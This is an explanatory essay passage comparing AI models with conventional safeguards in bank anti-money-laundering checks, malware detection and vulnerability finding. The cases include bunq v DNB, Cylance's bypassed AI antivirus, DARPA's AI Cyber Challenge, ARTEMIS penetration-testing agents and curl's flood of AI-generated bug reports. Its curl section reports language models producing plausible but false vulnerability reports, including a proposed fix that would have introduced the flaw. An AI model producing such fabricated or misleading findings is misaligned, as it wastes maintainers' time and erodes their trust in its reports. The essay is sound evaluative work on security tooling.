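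Biases are also easier to overlook in a model than in a written rule. Age influenced OCBC's scores more than any other input, and the model flags older customers disproportionately. The bank discovered this only when it analysed which inputs mattered, whereas a written rule to flag everyone over 70 would attract objections straight away. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may be more vulnerable to recruitment as mules, but they don't give false-alarm rates by age, which would show whether innocent older customers are investigated more often.

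Such analyses can be hard to interpret, even for the people who built the model. The paper reports that low account activity reduces a customer's score, then concludes that inactivity is a stronger sign of a mule, a conclusion that seems backwards.

It is also harder for a bank to justify refusing a customer's card when the decision came from a model, because a high score explains little. This matters less for money laundering, where banks are not allowed to disclose information about alerts, whether a model or a rule raised them. The analyst who handles the alert and the regulator who checks the analyst's work still need an explanation.

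### *bunq v De Nederlandsche Bank*

A regulator may also object to a bank's method before anyone has compared it with the alternative. This happened to bunq, a Dutch app-based bank. It gave each new private customer a "regular user profile" derived from customer data with the help of AI. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* gives examples of the profile's limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. The vast majority of customers fitted the profile, and bunq asked questions when a customer's behaviour no longer did.

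In 2019, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the central bank that supervises Dutch banks, ordered bunq to change its approach. A bank must establish the purpose and intended nature of its relationship with a customer before it begins. DNB argued that bunq only assumed a purpose at first and found out the real one later by watching payments. It also argued that a bank can't tell which payments are unusual for a particular customer if it gives every customer the same profile.

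On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, rejected both arguments. The law specifies what a bank must be able to establish but not how. According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, the tribunal held that a reasoned assumption was enough for bunq to assess a new customer's risks. Later monitoring only tested whether the assumption still held. DNB's complaint about monitoring failed too because it depended on the complaint about the profile. The tribunal also allowed bunq to update business customers' records from information it already had, without questioning them again.

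But the tribunal upheld findings of other violations. bunq had not properly investigated where some customers' money came from, and it had broken the rules on politically exposed persons, whose public positions make them a higher corruption risk.

The two sides described the ruling differently. bunq (2022) called it a landmark victory for modern technology over a system "resting squarely on the honesty of fraudsters", meaning on what customers say about themselves. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) began with the violations that DNB had proved, then acknowledged that it had not sufficiently substantiated some of the others. DutchNews.nl's headline, *Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules* (2022), is fair, but the ruling doesn't establish that bunq's method works better, because it turned on DNB's failure to meet its burden of proving the method unlawful.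 bunq could have tested whether its method catches more launderers than a questionnaire by using both on the same new customers.

### The €2.6 million fine

DNB fined bunq €2.6 million on 6 May 2025, for different conduct from that in its earlier action over the bank's use of AI. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq did not sufficiently follow up warning signs about four high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022.

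bunq's system had raised plenty of alerts. The full decision, DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), describes how analysts often dismissed them without giving a reason, or for reasons that DNB could not follow. One customer who traded cryptocurrency set off 248 alerts, and 194 of them showed no sign that anyone had assessed them. An analyst cleared another of the alerts partly because of the customer's "good business related income", although the only evidence of income in the file was a payslip. In another case, bunq's profile of a flower trader anticipated €20,000 to €40,000 a month. The trader later told bunq to expect about €1.5 million a month, and an analyst accepted this without further questions, even though much of the money came from Russia and Belarus.

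These were mainly failures by people handling alerts. DNB also found that the monitoring system had missed some conspicuous transactions, but did not blame AI for this. When bunq objected to the fine and defended its combination of rules and machine learning, DNB (2025) replied that the design was primarily up to the bank and that it had judged only the results.

The case shows why a comparison of detection systems must include what happens after an alert. In the cryptocurrency trader's file, 22% of alerts had any explanation. Suppose analysts properly examine that share of all alerts, and a system flags 90% of launderers, each with one alert. Only about 20% of launderers would face a real investigation. A system that flagged every launderer would raise that to 22%.

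bunq argued that DNB expected too much. Its analysts had to deal with thousands of files, while DNB had studied four in great detail. bunq had also reported transactions by all four customers to the authorities. DNB answered that the quality of the investigations mattered more than the number of alerts or reports.

bunq objected to DNB's own use of a model, too. To choose which private customers' files to inspect, DNB had used software that looks for statistically unusual customers. bunq complained that this method risked built-in bias, lacked context and was a black box, which are common objections to banks' models. DNB replied that its supervisors made the final selection and that being selected implied nothing about the quality of a file.

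DNB found 24 of the 36 files it examined deficient. According to bunq, eight of the ten more recent files met the standard, which would mean that 22 of the first 26 did not. Because DNB had sought out high-risk and unusual customers, these figures don't measure how often bunq failed across all its customers. DNB didn't need to establish that rate, since the law requires adequate checks on every customer.

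DNB rejected bunq's objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed the following month. DNB has since fined ABN AMRO, a much older bank, for similar failings. Drimble's *DNB beboet ABN AMRO met €8,5 miljoen voor gebrekkige witwascontroles* (2026) reports that the fine was €8.5 million, for not investigating five high-risk files deeply enough.

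## Malware detection: learned detectors against lists of known threats

A bank's rules describe behaviour that might be criminal, such as any payment above $10,000. The traditional rules in antivirus software are much narrower. Each one describes a piece of malware (malicious software), or a group of related ones, that somebody has already found. Antivirus companies call these descriptions signatures, and their scanners compare the files on a computer with a long list of them. Many companies now also use models that have learned what malware tends to look like. (AI that searches honest programs for security flaws does a different job.)

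### Signatures and scores

The simplest signature is a hash, a short string of the kind platforms use to recognise known images of child abuse. A hash match is almost never wrong, but changing a single byte of the file changes the hash. YARA rules, named after a pattern-matching tool, are more flexible. An analyst picks distinctive text or byte sequences and specifies which of them a file must contain to match. The rule still matches an altered copy that keeps those parts.

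New malware cannot have a signature until somebody has identified it, as *Assessing the Effectiveness of YARA Rules for Signature-Based Malware Detection and Classification* (2021) points out. *FARM* (2026) cites an industry figure of more than 300,000 Windows malware samples detected each day. Analysts would need 25,000 hours a day to spend five minutes on each.

A learned detector can assess a file that nobody has seen before. The detector in *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) first turns each file into 2,568 numbers that describe features such as its size, how random its bytes look, whether it contains web addresses and which certificate identifies its publisher. A model of many small decision trees, like OCBC's, learns which combinations are common in past malware and gives each new file a score. The developer then chooses the score at which the software raises an alarm, often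 so that it flags 1% of harmless files.

Suppose a criminal makes 1,000 slightly different copies of a program that steals passwords. A hash of the first copy matches only that copy. Small changes leave most of the 2,568 numbers roughly the same, so the learned detector probably gives all 1,000 copies similar scores and can catch the other 999 before anyone reports them.

### The same files judged both ways

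Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024), in *SLIFER*, ran signatures and two learned models on two collections of Windows files. The signatures were 2,700 YARA rules from public websites. One model used features like those above, and the other read each file's raw bytes. The last row of the table shows the results when the system flags a file if the signatures or either model flags it.

| | Caught, files from before 2018 | False alarms | Caught, files from April 2022 | False alarms |
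|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 15% | 0.5% | 34% | 0.9% |
| Model using features | 91% | 0.4% | 75% | 0.3% |
| Model using raw bytes | 78% | 2.0% | 74% | 4.8% |
| All three | 94% | 2.5% | 88% | 5.8% |

The model using features caught far more malware than the signatures and raised fewer false alarms. The signatures had an unfair advantage on the 2022 files because the researchers collected rules until November 2023, so some rules could have been written in response to malware in the test. The model had learned from files several years older. However, the signature list had only 2,700 public rules, and a commercial product with many more would do better.

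The model's false-alarm rate also depends on how a product handles files the model can't process. These made up about 5% of the older collection, and most were harmless. The table counts them as passed, but a product that blocked them would have a false-alarm rate of 12%.

Combining the three methods caught less malware than it would have if their misses had been unrelated. In the 2022 files, 12% of the malware escaped all three, rather than about 4%, because some malware was hard for every method to detect. The methods mostly mistook different harmless files for malware, so their combined false alarm rate was 5.8%, close to the 6.0% total of their separate rates.

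### Why old test files flatter a detector

Researchers often test a learned detector by pooling files from several years, training it on a random selection and testing it on the rest. The training data then includes files newer than some of the test files. Malware comes in families of related programs, and a random selection will probably include at least one member of each family, so most of the malware in the test is closely related to programs in the training data. In real use, a new family has no relatives in the training data.

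Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this matters, using about 130,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, of which 10% were malware. They scored two well-known detectors by F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of malware caught:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

The two detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83 when the training and test sets both mixed apps from different dates. When the researchers trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

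A high share of malware in the test can hide this decline. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malware, the same detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96 even when trained on older apps and tested on newer ones. But a detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.95. Pendlebury and colleagues also warn against taking harmless and malicious apps from different years, because a model can then score well by detecting an app's age.

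Signature lists also get worse if nobody updates them, so none of this is an argument for going back to them. A fair comparison would let each method update on its normal schedule and test both only on files that appeared afterwards. *TESSERACT* shows how quickly learned detectors age, but it didn't include a signature list, so it doesn't show whether older detectors still beat one.

### Results on newer files

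*EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 30 Windows detectors, all trained on files from 2017 or earlier. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.99 on other files from the same collection, but 0.78 on files dated 2019 to 2022, where most of the others scored between 0.5 and 0.7. MalConv, the second-best detector on the older files, also scored 0.99 on them but only 0.52 on the newer ones. The first test alone would have given a buyer almost no reason to choose the detector that did better on the newer files.

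These dates came from timestamps inside the files, which are often wrong. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, examined 2.9 million Windows files and found substantial timestamp errors in both harmless and malicious files. Criminals falsify timestamps to mislead investigators, and some ordinary build tools replace the date with a fixed marker. The EXE-Bench figures are therefore a poor guide to when each detector started to fail. The overall drop is more trustworthy because the newer collection dates from 2022, although some of the drop may reflect a different mix of malware.

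EMBER2024 uses a better date, the day somebody first submitted the file to VirusTotal, which scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Joyce and colleagues trained their detector on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the next 12. It caught 94.5% of the malware with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is a good result for an untuned model, but the detector still missed about 16,700 of the 303,000 malicious files, and a false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for many uses.

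Twelve weeks is a short time for a detector to age, and developers can retrain it, but retraining doesn't always keep it accurate. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) used two-month windows of data with periodic retraining. Accuracy stayed around 98% for four malware families but dropped to 60% in the middle of the year for a fifth, Wacatac. An extended edition of the Android study, *TESSERACT* (2024), also found that retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

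Joyce and colleagues also collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the products on VirusTotal detected at first. On these files, the learned detector's PR AUC (precision averaged over all possible catch rates, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.997 to 0.572.

Part of that fall comes from the mix of files. Only 2% of the files in this test were malicious, compared with half in the ordinary test, and precision drops when malware is rarer. But the mix can't explain most of the fall, because the detector scored 0.899 in a third test, on families absent from the training data, where only about 1% of files were malicious. The chance that a harmless file outscored a malicious one doesn't depend on the mix, and it rose from 0.3% in the ordinary test to 4.6% on the malware that the products had missed.

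The antivirus products also supplied the reference labels. A file counted as malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it when it was scanned again a month or more later, and as harmless if none did. Joyce and colleagues discarded the cases in between. As in the Norwegian bank study, catching malware that the existing products never recognised therefore counts as a false alarm. The set of 6,315 contains only malware that the industry missed at first and found later.

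### Language models on the hardest files

Security companies give especially difficult files to human analysts, who take each program apart to work out what it does. Microsoft built an AI agent, Project Ire, to do this work using a language model and the kinds of tools analysts use. In August 2025, Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* described a test on nearly 4,000 files that none of the company's other automated systems could classify. Of the files the agent flagged as malware, 89% were malware. It wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files and caught only 26% of the malware.

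These three figures imply that about 55% of the files were malicious. The agent caught roughly 570 of some 2,200 malicious files and wrongly flagged about 70 harmless ones. This is a clear gain over the other automated systems, which had classified none of these files. It is hard to compare the agent with the experts due to review the files, because Microsoft gave no error rate for the experts. Precision would be far lower on ordinary files, about 6% if 1% of them were malicious and the other rates stayed the same. According to Microsoft's *Project Ire*, the company will deploy the agent as Binary Analyzer within the organisation responsible for Defender, its suite of security products.

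### An opponent who adapts

A gap in a signature list usually covers one program or one family, and a new entry closes it. A learned detector's gaps can be much wider. In the example of the 1,000 copies, similar scores help only if they are above the threshold. If the first copy scores just below it, most of the other 999 probably get through too.

Misses can also be concentrated in one kind of malware. The combined system in the *SLIFER* experiment, which included signatures, caught at least 95% of the samples in each of five of the seven kinds in the 2022 collection. But it caught only 43% of keyloggers, which record what somebody types, and these made up two-thirds of the misses despite being only a seventh of the malware.

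An attacker can look for such a gap deliberately. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that in 2019 security researchers showed they could make Cylance, a commercial AI-based antivirus product, classify most known malware as harmless. The vendor, BlackBerry Cylance (2019), confirmed a flaw but denied that it was a "universal bypass". Within days, the company had fixed the version that scores files in the cloud.

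A detector's error rate on past malware may not hold once attackers adapt to it. Cylance's miss rate on ordinary malware could have been excellent the day before the researchers published, and customers still couldn't have used it to predict how the product would handle malware altered to exploit the flaw. Testing a detector on malware newer than its training data doesn't solve this problem. The people who wrote the malware in EMBER2024's last 12 weeks had no reason to evade Joyce and colleagues' detector, because nobody was using it to protect a computer, but they had strong reason to evade the products on VirusTotal. This gives a research model an advantage over commercial products that it would lose if it became widely used.

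Attackers adapt to signatures too, and more often, since almost any change to a program defeats a hash. But each defeated signature helps them with only one program, while a way past a model may work for everything they send until the vendor finds and fixes the flaw.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Security software can also do great damage without an attacker. On 19 July 2024 an update from the American company CrowdStrike crashed customers' Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The update was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found downtime at 759 American hospitals.

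A faulty content update, not a learned model, caused the outage. The update contained hand-written patterns for recognising suspicious behaviour, which CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) calls "separate and distinct" from its AI detection. A definition file let each pattern use 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Earlier patterns had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never read that position. One of the new patterns required a specific value there, and the software tried to read past the end of its data and crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had approved the pattern because the checker was also written for 21 values.

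The CrowdStrike outage shows how large a failure can get when millions of machines receive the same update at once. A bad update to a learned model could spread in the same way. But CrowdStrike ships its AI models by a safer route, in full software releases that go through extensive testing, whereas the hand-written patterns went out through a faster channel meant for responding to new threats. A method that needs constant updates also gives its vendor more chances to send out a bad one.

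Error rates do not measure the risk of a shared failure. CrowdStrike's product could have had excellent results in a test on a million files on 18 July, so buyers have to consider the harm from a shared failure separately. Vendors can limit that harm. CrowdStrike now releases such updates in stages and gives customers more control over when they install them. If the first stage had covered 1% of the 8.5 million machines and the company had stopped there, only 85,000 would have crashed. But machines in later stages wait longer for protection against new attacks.

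### Products that use both

Customers rarely have to choose between signatures and a learned detector. The products on VirusTotal use signatures, learned models and other methods, and many also monitor programs as they run. In March, AV-Comparatives' independent *Malware Protection Test* (2026) measured 20 consumer products at three points, using 10,000 malware samples.

| | Average share of malware stopped | Average number missed |
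|---|---|---|
| Scan without an internet connection | 91.2% | 880 |
| Scan with an internet connection | 96.8% | 320 |
| After running whatever the scans missed | 99.79% | 21 |

The later layers matter, since Panda's product detected only 56% of the malware offline but stopped 99.17% in the end. An internet connection helps partly because the vendor can compare files with its latest information. Criminals also find it harder to adapt to detection that runs partly on the vendor's servers.

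Better protection didn't require more false alarms. Kaspersky let through 3 of the 10,000 and had 2 false alarms, while Panda let through 83 and had 54. Microsoft Defender, which comes with Windows and which many home users already rely on, let through 7 and had 3 false alarms, so a paid product has very little room to do better on this test.

The test measures whole products, so it can't show how much of the protection comes from learned models. AV-Comparatives also stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested the products a month later with their latest updates, which gave vendors about four weeks to add signatures. But it made the test harder by removing some of the samples that every product detected. The 99.79% figure is good evidence of protection against malware that has been around for a month, but weaker evidence for new malware.

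The 20 products are also less varied than they appear, because ten of them use one of three detection engines, made by Bitdefender, Avira and Avast. Avast, AVG and Norton share an engine and had identical results in every column, including nine false alarms each. If a company protected half its computers with Avast and half with Norton, hoping that one would catch what the other missed, the same malware would probably get past both.

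## Finding flaws in software: AI against scanners and human testers

Malware detectors look for programs written to do harm. Attackers also exploit vulnerabilities, which are security flaws in legitimate programs, so developers try to find and fix those flaws first. Most have relied on some mix of code scanners, fuzzers and human testers. A scanner reads source code without running it and flags any code that matches a rule. A fuzzer runs the program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records any that make it crash. Human testers study the code or probe a live system as an attacker would. The alternative to AI can be any of these methods, or no checking at all, since nobody has ever checked a great deal of the world's software.

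### Code scanners

Scanners both miss flaws and raise false alarms. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared the results of two popular scanners with manual checks of the same code samples. CodeQL missed 66% of the vulnerable samples, and a third of its alerts were wrong. Semgrep missed 46%, and about half of its alerts were wrong.

Many false alarms arise because a rule examines too little of the program. One function may check a value before another uses it, and a scanner that can't connect the two will report a missing check. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) adds that rules take a lot of work to maintain because someone has to adapt them as the code changes. But the same false alarms tend to recur, so fixing one rule can remove many of them. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query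 Refinements* (2026), rewritten rules for Java programs removed 409 of 500 false alarms and kept 7 of 8 correct alerts, though eight alerts are too few to tell how many real flaws the new rules would stop reporting.

*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested language models and the free edition of Semgrep on four website plugins with known flaws. Semgrep missed all four flaws and reported 19 other issues. The models found three, with a detection rate of up to 63%. Some of Semgrep's 19 alerts may have been real problems, and better rules might have caught more, so this small test supports trying a model but is weak evidence for dropping a scanner.

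A model's findings can also vary between runs. If it finds a flaw in 63% of runs, three independent runs will all miss that flaw about 5% of the time. But repetition doesn't help with a flaw the model never detects, like the fourth one here, and each run can add new false reports. A scanner with fixed rules produces the same results every time it checks the same code, so if an alert disappears after a repair, the developer can trust that the change in the code removed it.

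### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Nobody usually knows how many flaws a program contains, so it is hard to count the ones a search misses. DARPA, the American defence research agency, avoided this problem in its AI Cyber Challenge by planting 63 flaws in real open-source programs. In the final, in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help. Together they found 54 of the flaws and repaired 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. DARPA says that the teams repaired 68% of the flaws they found, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found.

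The contest had no conventional competitor, so Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran an ordinary fuzzer three times on the same programs. The fuzzer found 34 flaws and missed 22 that the AI systems had found. Combined with the total of 54, these figures give a paired comparison.

| | At least one AI system found it | No AI system found it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer found it | 32 | 2 | 34 |
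| Fuzzer missed it | 22 | 7 | 29 |
| Total | 54 | 9 | 63 |

The AI systems helped most with Java programs, where the fuzzer found 4 of 23 flaws and the AI systems found another 14. In C programs, the fuzzer found 30 of 40 and the AI systems added 8. Java programs often expect input in a strict format, which the fuzzer's random changes tend to break, whereas a language model can read the code and work out the format. Of the 22 extra flaws, 15 were in challenges that showed which code had recently changed. Developers have this information too, so checking each change as it arrives is a promising use for AI.

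All seven AI systems included fuzzers, though, so the table compares AI combined with fuzzing against fuzzing alone. It also pools the seven systems' results. The best single system found 43 flaws, according to the winning team's *ATLANTIS* (2025). That is still more than the fuzzer's 34, even though Zhang and colleagues ran the fuzzer in ideal laboratory conditions, while the contest systems had to handle dozens of programs at once.

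Several systems failed for reasons unrelated to their ability to find flaws. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably knocked out two teams. The winning system silently failed on every challenge from one Java project. In both cases, one cause produced several failures. Silent failures are particularly dangerous because a scan that never ran can look like one that found nothing.

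DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total cost of $359,000 for computing and language models, or about $152 per successful task, which is easy to misread as the cost per flaw. These figures imply about 2,360 successful tasks. The count is that high because a "task" could be demonstrating a flaw, patching it, judging a scanner's alert or linking these results together, and several teams could succeed at the same one. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws that the teams found gives about $6,600 per flaw, although the total also covers the patches and some real, unplanted flaws.

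### Ten professionals and a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with security professionals on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for vulnerabilities for at least ten hours. They also ran several AI agents, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, and counted what ARTEMIS found in its first ten hours. One version used only OpenAI's GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The human row in the table is an average, and its cost is based on a typical American salary of about $60 an hour.

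| | Reports | Valid | Share valid | Cost of ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 7.1 | 6.9 | 97% | $600 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 82% | $590 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 55% | $182 |

The mixed version came second on a score that combined the severity and technical difficulty of the flaws, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. In the abstract, this result appears alongside a cost of $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants", but only 55% of the $18 version's reports were valid. The mixed version cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional. Neither cost includes the researcher who watched the agents throughout and could stop them.

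Results depended heavily on the software around the model. When both agents ran on GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored higher than half of the professionals, but CyAgent, an older agent, scored below all of them. An organisation that tests one agent therefore learns little about another, even if both use the same model.

Eight of the professionals found a serious flaw that ARTEMIS found only when the researchers gave it hints. Exploiting it meant using a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. Both versions of ARTEMIS found a flaw in an old server that no human found. Modern browsers refused to open the server's web page and the people gave up, but ARTEMIS didn't use a browser. The two sides missed these flaws for different reasons, which is a good argument for using both.

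The professionals also missed many flaws. On average, each found only 14% of the 49 distinct vulnerabilities the group found, and most were found by only one or two people. A company that hires one tester for ten hours gets far less protection than "tested by a professional" suggests, though real tests usually last one or two weeks and would find more. The models tested are also well behind today's, so the agents' miss rates are probably out of date. To decide whether to spend its next $600 on an agent or another person, a company would need to know how many of the agent's nine valid findings its current testers had missed.

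### What it costs to check a report

The fee for an AI agent doesn't cover the work of finding out which of its reports are wrong. A scanner's false alarm is usually crude, and a developer who knows the code can often dismiss it in a few minutes. But a false report from a language model may include a detailed explanation, a severity rating and a proposed repair, and an expert may have to check the whole argument to find the error.

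If checking a report takes $c$ hours on average and a share $v$ of reports are valid, then

$$\text{checking time per real flaw} = \frac{c}{v}.$$

Suppose a scanner's alerts take five minutes each to check and 5% are right. Developers then spend 100 minutes checking alerts for each real flaw they find. If an AI's reports take five hours each to check and half are right, developers spend ten hours per real flaw. The AI is ten times as precise, but finding each real flaw takes developers six times as long.

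Including the cost of refuting false reports can reverse the cost ranking in the university test. Counting only the cost of ten hours' work, a valid finding cost about $30 from the GPT-5 version, $66 from the mixed version and $87 from a professional. If an expert paid $60 an hour needs five hours to refute each false report, those costs rise to about $280, $132 and $96. The GPT-5 version becomes more expensive per valid finding than a professional once refuting a false report takes more than about 70 minutes. Some of its mistakes would have taken much less time to refute, such as reporting a successful login when the server had sent it back to the login page.

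One remedy is to require proof that a machine can check. In DARPA's contest, a system reported a flaw by submitting an input that made the program misbehave, which the organisers could run. Most teams' submissions were more than 80% accurate. Patches are harder to check, because a patch can stop the crash without removing the flaw, or break something that no test covers. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code write patches for the planted flaws, and 53 passed every automatic check, but experts found that 20 of these (38%) were wrong. The work cost about $120 in model usage. It also took a person-week of manual work, which would cost $2,400 at $60 an hour, or 20 times as much as the model usage.

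### curl: from worthless reports to too many good ones

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated 30 billion installations and a small team of maintainers. Anyone can send them a vulnerability report, and until January 2026 they paid rewards for genuine ones. In May 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project, wrote that it had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help", in a post quoted by Willison (2025).

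Two months later, Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model, and only about 5% of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of these people had only three hours a week for curl, so a single false report could take up all of that time.

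Deleting all the AI slop unread would have raised the share of genuine reports only from 5% to about 6%, because another 75% were also not genuine vulnerabilities. Stenberg suspected AI in many of those too, but couldn't tell. He explained in RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop* that before language models, a detailed report was evidence that somebody had spent time testing. Once anyone could generate one in a minute, the maintainers lost a useful way of deciding which reports deserved attention.

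curl ended its rewards at the end of January 2026. The project's announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, said that they gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". The quality of reports then improved dramatically. By April, Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the share of confirmed vulnerabilities at about 15% to 16%, even though nearly every report showed signs of AI. Ending the rewards probably drove away some careless reporters, but better models must also have helped, since the number of good reports grew as well.

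More good reports meant more work. By May, the project was receiving more than one report a day, according to *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), up from about two a week in mid-2025. The table assumes five hours of checking per report in both periods.

| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 2 | 7 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15.5% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities per week | 0.1 | 1.1 |
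| Hours of checking per week | 10 | 35 |
| Hours of checking per confirmed vulnerability | 100 | 32 |

Each confirmed vulnerability now took about a third as much checking, but the maintainers' total workload more than tripled even before they fixed anything. They stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026) called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while and knew of no harm from it, but said it was too early to be sure.

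In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free AI service for important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers classed 5 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, 36 as ordinary bugs, 3 as not bugs and 1 as completely wrong. The repair proposed in the completely wrong report would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix.

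The scanner's precision was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real problem counts. The 11% is lower than curl's average for the year, partly because the maintainers had recently raised their standard for low-severity vulnerabilities. They now dismiss more problems that are very unlikely to arise in practice.

The number of findings is also a poor measure of their importance. In September, the same AI service had led to the discovery of a much more serious flaw, which could in rare circumstances let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. The curl project gave it a severity of "high", a rating it had used only twice since 2021, and brought forward its next release. Finding one flaw that serious could easily justify the work of checking 45 minor findings.

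Stenberg wrote in October that slop had practically disappeared since the spring and that the problem was now "high volume, high quality". As of November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as its reward programme had produced between 2019 and July 2025. Since 26 October, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and repair them. It still takes more serious reports privately and offers no rewards. The maintainers accepted that publishing minor flaws before they are fixed gives attackers a little more time to use them, because they could no longer keep up.

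### Unreviewed and audited code

If nobody has reviewed a program, an AI tool has no existing safeguard to replace, so even a mediocre one can be a large improvement. After DARPA's contest, the finalists used their systems to search real software and had found 83 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Finding flaws helps only if somebody has time to check and repair them. Otherwise the reports pile up, and a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to an attacker who steals it.

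curl's maintainers already used fuzzers, scanners and outside audits, so AI had to find what experts had missed. It clearly did. But those findings show that AI is useful in addition to experts, and they can't show that AI could replace them, because nobody gave the AI a fresh copy of curl containing all the flaws that people had already fixed. An AI tool that found every remaining flaw in audited code might still miss some that a human auditor would have caught in the first week.

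The order of the tests matters too. The first good tool to scan a program can report all the easy flaws, and once the maintainers fix them, the next tool has a harder job. AISLE, a security company, advertises that it found six curl vulnerabilities after tools from OpenAI and Anthropic found none. Going second makes its result more impressive, but AISLE chose which comparison to publish, and Anthropic's service found the serious flaw in September. A fairer test would give every tool the same old version of curl and record which of the flaws discovered since then each one finds. The testers would have to use only flaws discovered after the models were trained, because a model could report earlier ones from its training data.

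### When to add AI and when to drop the scanner

Adding AI to a scanner is well justified if someone has time to deal with the reports. The scanner costs little to run, the AI can find flaws that no rule describes, and curl's experience shows that this works even on heavily tested code. A team with little time could let the AI check only new changes and accept only reports with a working demonstration of the flaw.

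Letting AI discard a scanner's alerts is riskier than having it help rewrite the scanner's rules. DARPA's contest included 13 alerts, 8 of them real. Two teams that relied mainly on a language model's judgement classified 10 and 9 of the 13 correctly, while a team that called every alert real would have classified 8 correctly. Newer models would probably do better, but if AI discards an alert about a real flaw, nobody is likely to notice. By contrast, a developer can read a rewritten rule and test it on old flaws before using it.

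The published evidence doesn't yet support dropping scanners or fuzzers in general. Semgrep failed on four plugins, but that sample is too small to generalize from, and five of the seven finalists in DARPA's contest used conventional code analysis as well as AI and fuzzers. An attacker can run a free scanner on any open-source program in minutes, so a flaw that a scanner would catch is particularly bad to leave in place.

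A team can gather better evidence by running both the scanner and the AI for a year and recording which of them found each confirmed flaw. Suppose the scanner raises 2,000 alerts that take five minutes each to check, and the AI also finds every real flaw among them. The team has then spent 167 hours checking alerts without finding anything the AI missed. At five hours a report and curl's confirmation rate of about 15%, spending that time on more AI reports would yield about five more vulnerabilities. But if the year's total was 100 confirmed flaws, the true share that only the scanner would catch could still be as high as 3%, so the team might begin by turning off only the rules that produce the most false alarms.

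## Turning a comparison into a decision

A team that has run a scanner and an AI side by side for a year must then decide whether to replace the scanner, keep it and add the AI, or wait and spend the money on better scanner rules. Anyone with an existing safeguard has the same three options. Error rates alone aren't enough to make the choice, because they don't measure how much harm each error does or what each option costs to run.

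### Adding up the harm

One way to choose is to estimate a total monthly cost for each option:

$$\text{total cost} = K + \sum_i n_i h_i,$$

where $K$ is the running cost, $n_i$ is the number of errors to expect from failure mode $i$, and $h_i$ is the harm that one such error does. The best option has the smallest total. Misses and false alarms need separate entries because they hurt different people in different ways. So does any error that an attacker can repeat at will, since past tests are a poor guide to how often it will happen.

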